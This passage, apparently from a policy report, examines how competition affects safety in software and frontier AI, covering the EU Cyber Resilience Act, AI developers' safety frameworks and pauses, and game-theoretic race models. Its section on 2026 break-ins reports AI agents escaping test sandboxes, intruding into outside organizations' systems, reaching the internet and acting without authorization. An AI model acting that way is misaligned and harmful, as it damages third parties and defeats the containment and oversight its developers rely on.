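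Internet Explorer's history also suggests that a lack of competition can be harmful. After Microsoft beat Netscape, it released version 6 in 2001 and no other major version until 2006. It announced version 7, with a promise of better security, only after the rival browser Firefox began to win users.

Competition can lead a company to release a program too early but also to patch it faster. Before release, customers can see the date and the features but not the flaws, so a company gains more from speed than from care. After a flaw becomes public, customers can see which companies have fixed it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* found that publishing information about flaws speeds up patches. Jo estimated that a fixed deadline for publication shortened the wait for a patch by about 50 days, ten times the effect of having one fewer competitor.

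The patching model predicts the same combination, so fast patching is weak evidence that a company took enough care before release. Fast patching also doesn't protect customers who don't install the patch, as Code Red and Slammer showed.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security work that buyers can't see. It applies to most software and connected devices sold in the EU, wherever the maker is based. The Act entered into force in December 2024, but its requirements take effect in stages.

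| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| June 11, 2026 | Rules for approving the organizations that will assess products |
| September 11, 2026 | Makers must report flaws that attackers are already using, and severe security incidents |
| December 11, 2027 | Requirements for secure design, safe default settings, free security updates and assessment before sale |

As of October 2026, makers therefore have to report such flaws and incidents but do not yet have to meet the Act's design requirements. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the flaw or incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market.

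From December 2027, makers may not sell a product with a known flaw that attackers could exploit. They must also provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of a company's worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. Many of these requirements resemble those Microsoft adopted in 2004, but they apply to every competitor, as the rule in the two-firm example does.

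The Act has gaps. For most products, the maker can do the assessment itself. Makers that need an outside assessor will still choose and pay the assessor, as companies did under the Common Criteria. Online services sold on their own mostly fall under a separate EU law, so the Act would do little about an intrusion like the one in 2023.

The EU is also changing who pays for the harm. Under a directive that member states must apply to new products from December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and its maker can't use a license to disclaim liability under the directive. People can claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed data without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help businesses recover what a worm like Code Red costs them.

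## Frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others compete for customers, investors and researchers, and many American officials also see them as representing the United States in a race with China. Between July and September 2026, four of these companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work, without a formal agreement that their rivals would stop too.

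These companies had published their own safety rules years before the break-ins, but by the spring of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both rewritten theirs to take into account what rivals might do.

### The release race after ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google's management declared a "code red" within weeks, according to The New York Times, and in February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. A day later Microsoft began offering a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology in its Bing search engine. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations because the chatbot had insulted and threatened users in long ones.

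In April 2023 The New York Times quoted an internal email in which Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about things the company could fix later. This was one executive's opinion, but his reason was that whoever started first might win the whole market, as in the two-firm example.

Other decisions from the same period don't fit that pattern. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. OpenAI spent about six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023.

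In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no major developer announced a pause. The pause would have halted the companies' main line of work, whereas the recombinant DNA moratorium had asked biologists to give up a few kinds of experiment.

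### Promises about dangerous abilities

In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would have their models tested, partly by outsiders, before release. Anthropic published a more detailed plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies pledged to publish frameworks of this kind.

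A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. For each ability, the company sets a threshold and describes the safeguards a model above it would need. The company tests its models as they improve. If one crosses a threshold, the company must have the safeguards ready before it releases the model or, in some cases, before it trains the model further. At Seoul the companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set.

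One advantage of deciding on safeguards in advance is that nobody yet knows how much money a particular model will make. But each developer writes its own thresholds, runs most of the tests itself, and can revise its safety framework when a threshold becomes inconvenient.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

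A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability from one company's customers protects few people if the ability is already freely available elsewhere. But the clause also lets one careless company lower the standard for a more careful one, which can start a race to the bottom. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a race but not rule it out.

### Shorter tests and late documents

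Also in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, compared with months for earlier ones. Its sources, unnamed people who knew the testing process, linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. The allegation that OpenAI cut testing time is well sourced, but shorter tests are not necessarily worse.

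Late or missing safety documents are easier to confirm. Google first released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing the release as experimental. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a short account of the model's tests and limits. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework and published one in August.

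The dates show that companies were willing to delay publication, but not whether they had also postponed the tests or whether competition was the reason.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version, effective February 24, 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public "roadmap" of planned safety improvements.

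Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development, and the developer that stopped would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors were racing ahead.

Critics thought the change removed the one part of the policy that could force a costly decision. The newsletter Transformer titled its report on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned in the same Time article that danger might now increase gradually without setting off an alarm.

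Few documents in the seven cases are as explicit as this one, in which Anthropic gave its rivals as the reason for weakening a safety norm it had written itself. This doesn't show that any particular model became less safe, and nine months later Anthropic did delay its training, although no pledge required it to. The weak point in the company's argument is the assumption that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it, since every competitor can believe the same about itself.

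### Break-ins by AI agents

By 2026 the companies were selling and testing agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers test how well their models can hack, because a model that hacks well could help criminals. They run these tests in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no contact with real targets.

The table lists the main break-ins, mostly as they appear in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

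| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI | Agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| July 30 | Anthropic | Claude models broke into three organizations, which the company found by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| August 5 | Meta | A Muse model broke into another company during a security test |
| September 18 | Google | Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during a test |

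Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI attributed it to its own models. METR later found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had taken part. Google disclosed its case about four months after the event, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' activity more broadly. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

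The research group Transluce reported in September that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It said the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

### Misconfigured tests or haste?

Meta blamed its incident on a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI traced a later incident to a configuration error. On this view, the break-ins were technical mistakes that better-configured tests would have prevented, and they reveal little about competition.

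The companies were carrying out a safety measure when the break-ins happened, which favors this explanation. OpenAI had removed the usual guardrails from the models in its July test to find out what they could do, because it expected the sandbox to contain them. A company that never tested its models' hacking ability would have avoided this kind of accident but would have known less about its products.

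But the sandbox was itself a control measure, and the companies had put too little work into it. After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections its models might use to reach the internet. It then had AI agents search the remaining services for weaknesses, and they found some in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI could presumably have run such a search before July. Four developers also had similar failures within a few months, so bad luck at one company is a poor explanation.

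None of this shows that rivalry was the reason. A developer with no competitors could also have trusted a sandbox too much. Safety lapses can happen without competition, as when the operators of Three Mile Island never received a warning because nobody had the job of passing it on. The companies' public accounts describe technical faults. The case that haste was to blame would be much stronger if an email like Schillace's showed that a manager had refused a proposed check on the sandbox because a rival was about to release a model.

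Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links speed to mistakes. He argued in September that slower development would give companies time to reach "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He runs a competing company, so he knows how such work gets done, but he also has an interest in how the public sees it.

Many specialists had worried about competition before the break-ins. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Competition among developers or states tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts put the chance that this competition would lead to catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 16.6 percent if companies and governments carried on as before,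 and at 10 percent or less if they took practical precautions. These figures summarize opinions, but they suggest that the experts thought such precautions could greatly reduce the risk.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The companies stopped different kinds of work. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes later, when the model practices tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

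| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced August 18 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, announced August 31 | Break-ins during tests |
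| OpenAI | Training and much other work with its most capable models | 11 days, ending October 1 | A model in training reached the internet |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved in late September | Unauthorized behavior in internal tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to the company |

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved resources from training to safety work in August. Other companies seemed to be slowing down too. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He noted that the AI companies, unlike the drivers, had no formal agreement binding them.

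The September pause began after a model reached another company's chatbot from an environment OpenAI had meant to be offline. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on October 1, after repairing the weaknesses its agents found. It now trains its most capable models without internet access and plans to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate.

NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that on October 22, three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. OpenAI had therefore resumed training before the public could see outside assessments of its repairs.

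OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra before the company shelved it. On November 19, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers therefore waited less than two months for another new model.

### How costly was Anthropic's delay?

Anthropic's November delay is the most interesting case because the company says that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend.

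*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay very substantial. He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

The company also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems as well.

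Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is a skeptical account of the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, so outsiders could not check that it had moved. The company also kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. The shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason.

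The same article gives a good reason to think the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there could have brought legal trouble. The prospectus also warned that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents, but this one shows that Anthropic expected caution to hurt its competitive position.

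OpenAI and Anthropic did not lose the whole prize by stopping, unlike the careful firm in the two-firm example. Both kept selling existing models while training was paused, and a few weeks did not decide who won the market. The break-ins had also made carelessness riskier for the companies themselves, since regulators and customers were now watching. These conditions made a short pause tolerable, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would accept a delay of a year.

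Anthropic also showed some restraint before the summer's incidents. In October Amodei wrote that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders can't easily check how large the lead was, but if he is right, the delay was longer than any of the later pauses.

### Calls to slow down

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that governments' early steps on AI were at least a year behind the technology, and Anthropic published a proposal for a law on testing frontier models. At the end of July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked for the ability to slow down, a weaker demand than the six-month halt in the 2023 letter.

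Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on September 12. He gave two reasons for his more urgent tone. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what uncontrolled agents could do. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, and proposed three steps:

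- Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, so that they could check whether it followed its own safety rules.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- The United States and its allies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic immediately committed to accepting outside evaluators. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to accept evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

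If competing companies agree to delay releases, the agreement can look like an illegal cartel, a legal problem that the biologists of 1974 did not have. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. But Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety to win rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

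In a second essay on November 30, Amodei asked for a federal law that would bind all frontier developers. The law would require risk assessments when a company starts training a model or using it internally, since the summer's break-ins had involved models in use inside the companies. Regulators could block training or release if the risk was unacceptable. He said self-regulation was not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

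He also proposed that after training a much more capable model, a developer should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next generation, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted its own experimental 14-day version, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Anthropic wants a mandatory wait for everyone that is four to six times as long as the one it accepted alone. The two-firm example predicts this, since a firm loses much less under a binding rule than by holding back on its own. Anthropic may also have wanted to try out a short wait before asking for a longer one.

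Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed law but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to attract employees and customers. Amodei says recruits often tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and those companies then take more interest in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also has to race toward more powerful AI to keep this influence, and so encourages others to race too. He considers even the best current practices far from adequate.

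### The White House accord

President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown. On September 29 he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the results.

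Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't specify who the auditors should be or what they must test. Congress left a similar gap in 1838, when it required steamboat inspections without saying what counted as a sound boiler. The White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

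In October Trump created a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory incident reports, and he said developers are responsible when their products hack a website. The task force is also studying how existing liability law applies. Court rulings that made developers pay for such harm would reduce the externality even without a new safety law. The Federal Trade Commission has opened a separate investigation of several AI companies.

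### The argument about China

Opponents of slowing AI development often say that China would use the time to catch up. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Trump made a similar argument in September 2026, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

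Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in November that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that a complete halt would be neither feasible nor desirable. But he thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions. By his estimate, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is six months, a six-week delay uses up almost a quarter of it. He wants to protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and making American models harder to steal.

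Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that talk of a race can help create one. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but American policy could provoke it to do so. They warn that the United States might lose such a race, that fear of falling behind might lead to war, and that both countries might neglect safety until neither could control what it had built.

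The history of nuclear power partly supports this argument. In the 1950s, talk of a reactor race with the Soviet Union added to a hurry that energy needs did not justify. But a government's intentions are hard to judge from outside, and Chinese companies have produced models not far behind the American ones, whatever their government intends. American companies were also racing one another in early 2023, so rivalry with China cannot be the only source of the pressure.

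Chinese reactions show how hard it is to exercise restraint while competing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper Global Times treated Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The chip restrictions that would let American companies slow down safely may also make China less willing to cooperate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had raised a similar objection to his June essay, criticizing it for presenting AI as a strategic weapon of states.

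### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law on the safety of frontier models. The European Union and some states have passed laws on the subject.

| Place | When the duties apply | Main duties of frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft |
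| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise serious concerns |
| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois has also regulated particular uses of AI. Since January 2026, employers there have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, and have been barred from using it in ways that discriminate. The law regulates employers rather than the companies that train the models.

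The California and New York laws require companies to have and publish the kind of framework that was voluntary in 2023 and 2024, but leave most of the content to the company. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, but a developer that finds a promise too burdensome can usually revise the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. Such a law would have required Anthropic to explain its February 2026 decision but would not have prevented it.

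California's reporting rule might also miss incidents like those of 2026. A developer usually has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in immediate danger. But the law's definition mostly covers events that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurts nobody may fall outside the rule. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only under narrow conditions. Clayton's task force is considering a broader federal duty to report and has until early February 2027 to send its recommendations to the president.

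## Does competition itself cause the shortfall?

Most of the seven cases involved rivals of some kind, but they cannot show how often competition makes developers less careful, because they are cases people remember for their accidents. Other evidence avoids this problem: mathematical models of when a rival gives a developer a reason to take less care, a recent experiment that put people in an artificial race, and some field studies that cover projects and companies that turned out well along with those that turned out badly.

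### A race in which precautions cost time

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among teams to build the first very powerful AI system. The model could also apply to other races with a large prize for finishing first.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

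The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with dropping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ = 1, but only a fifth of that gap when μ = 5.

Suppose e and μ are both 1, and there are two teams, neither of which knows its own or its rival's capability. If both take every precaution, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the winner always succeeds. Now one team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99. Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01, which adds about 0.01 to its expected payoff. The cut also creates a 1 percent chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens about half the time, so this risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

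Once both teams reach a safety level of 0.5, neither gains by cutting precautions further. The winner then avoids disaster only half the time, so an extra 0.01 chance of winning adds 0.005 to a team's expected value, and the added danger subtracts the same amount. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected value is 0.25, instead of the 0.5 it would have been if both had kept every precaution.

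In the table's general formulas, x is a team's own capability, Δ is the leader's margin over the second team, and safety never exceeds 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster if μ is small | "Small" means | Chance of disaster if μ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en | 0 |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] |
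| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] | μ < e | 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

The last row follows from the choice facing the second team. To overtake the leader, it must be less safe than the leader by more than Δ, so its project would succeed with probability at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the second team would overtake it.

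With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater hostility between teams raises the risk, and in this case having more teams does too. More surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know how capable they are. A team that knows it is weak loses little by being reckless, because the added danger matters only if it wins, which is unlikely. Stronger teams must then cut their own safety measures to stay ahead. When every team's capability is public, the danger comes from close races, because the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

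More teams can also lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In this model, the only drawback of precautions is delay, so a team with no rival would take all of them. The model therefore assumes that competition causes the shortfall and cannot test whether it does. It is more useful for showing that the shortfall's size depends on how much a team gains by skipping precautions and how much it minds losing.

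### Do more rivals make a race more dangerous?

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reaches a different conclusion about the number of rivals. In his model, every player brings a product to market, and the less a player restrains its product, the better its chance of winning. If any player goes past a limit that nobody knows in advance, all of them suffer a catastrophe.

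In this model, a player who is more careful than the least careful player lowers their own chance of winning without reducing the shared danger. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win.

Suppose risk rises steadily as players loosen their restraints. Write N for the number of players and π for the prize, measured against a loss of 1 in a catastrophe. The number α measures how much looser restraints help a player win. In the safest stable outcome, if it falls short of complete recklessness, the chance of a catastrophe is

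1 / [1 + N²(1 + π/N) / ((N − 1)απ)]

In the table, the prize is worth a tenth of the loss. If there are two players and no catastrophe occurs, a player that is 10 percent less restrained than its rival wins 57 percent of the time when α is 3 and 95 percent of the time when α is 30.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
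| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

The risk of catastrophe is highest with two rivals, because with more players a small increase in recklessness is less likely to decide who wins, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. This holds as long as the prize is worth no more than the loss and newcomers don't want to win more than the existing players do. If a third player joined two others at α = 3 and valued the prize at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 6.7 to about 15 percent. Complete recklessness by everyone is always a stable outcome, because no single player can make the others safer by holding back.

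*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes riskier as more firms compete. The firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves some of it from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

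In the same model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Above that size, they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good, but they race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

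Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then work both faster and more carefully. Limiting computing power could therefore make a market with few firms less safe.

The two models also differ on whether one developer helps by holding back. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would set the pace. Polborn's first model supports that argument, because in it the least careful player determines everyone's risk. In the later model, if a firm can convince its rivals that it will go slowly and spend more on safety, they have a reason to slow down too. Nobody has shown which model better describes today's AI companies.

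### When rivals can agree to be careful

Askell and colleagues ask what would make it sensible for a company to develop AI responsibly when its rival might not. Let p be the chance, in the company's view, that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

The letters a to d stand for the company's payoffs in the four possible situations. The inequality leads to five conditions that favor cooperation:

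- The company trusts its rival to be careful (p is high).
- Both gain a lot if both are careful (a is high).
- A company that is careful alone loses little (b is not too low).
- A company that is careless alone gains little (c is low).
- Both suffer if both are careless (d is low).

In the two-firm example, no amount of trust in its rival is enough to persuade a firm to test. But suppose a firm's payoff is 50 if both firms test (a), 0 if only it tests (b), 40 if only its rival tests (c) and 10 if neither does (d). It should then test if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to test. Raising b to 5, perhaps because some customers would stay with a firm that tested and finished late, lowers the threshold to about 33 percent. Cutting c to 30, for example with a fine, has the same effect.

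Trust and distrust can also build on themselves, since a company has more reason to take care when it sees its rival doing so, and less when it doesn't. Askell and colleagues point out that companies deal with each other repeatedly, which usually makes cooperation easier because each can respond to what the other did. This advantage would largely disappear if a single breakthrough put one company years ahead, since its rivals would have no later chance to respond.

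Some races need no intervention to make them safer. The computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues modeled races in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work and tend to copy the most successful choice. Han (2022) summarizes the results in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*. Developers often settle on the choice that is best for everyone, which is sometimes safe work and sometimes faster, unsafe work whose benefits outweigh the danger. They choose speed when safety would be better only in a middle range between these cases. Penalizing all unsafe work reduces the problem in that range but also holds back useful innovation elsewhere. In the model, penalizing only developers who break a voluntary promise avoids most of that loss.

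### An experiment with 338 players

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos later tested how people behave in such a race, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

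Players earned more in each round for choosing an unsafe move. Two safe players got 1 unit each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one player chose the unsafe move, that player got 2.4 units and the other got 0.6. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who chose unsafe moves half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

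Over the expected nine rounds, two players who were always safe would average 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would average about 61 in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. The incentive for both players to be careful therefore differed greatly across the groups.

The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round on. Participants chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two groups.

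The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected players in the 90 percent group to be more careful than those in the 60 percent group, but there was almost no difference. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe moves, but it did not. They added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, so its higher rate of unsafe moves is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would be.

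The better-known findings come from exploratory analyses, in which researchers look for patterns they did not commit to testing beforehand. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their rival had just done so. In a simple analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. But the effect was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others overall. In that analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds by only about 1.3 if the player's own last move had been safe, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

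The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one full version of the analysis, players who were further behind took more risks if both players had just made safe moves (p = 0.048). In an otherwise identical version that left out each player's first move, the result was not significant (p = 0.113). If the player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimates suggest that players who were ahead took slightly more risks. This may be partly because players get ahead by making unsafe moves, so those in front tend to prefer them.

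Participants in the experiment chose the unsafe move more than half the time, even though the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. This rules out one explanation other than competition, that they were careless because someone else would bear the harm. But every participant had a rival, and unsafe moves also earned more in each round, so the results can't show how much safer people would have been alone. A group playing for a fixed reward without a rival would have helped answer that question.

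### Rushed protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, so a scientist who keeps improving a structure risks letting another laboratory publish before them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the archive to study how this risk affects the quality of the work. The archive suits this study because it includes objective measures of each structure's quality. It also contains both good and bad work, so they did not have to start from known failures.

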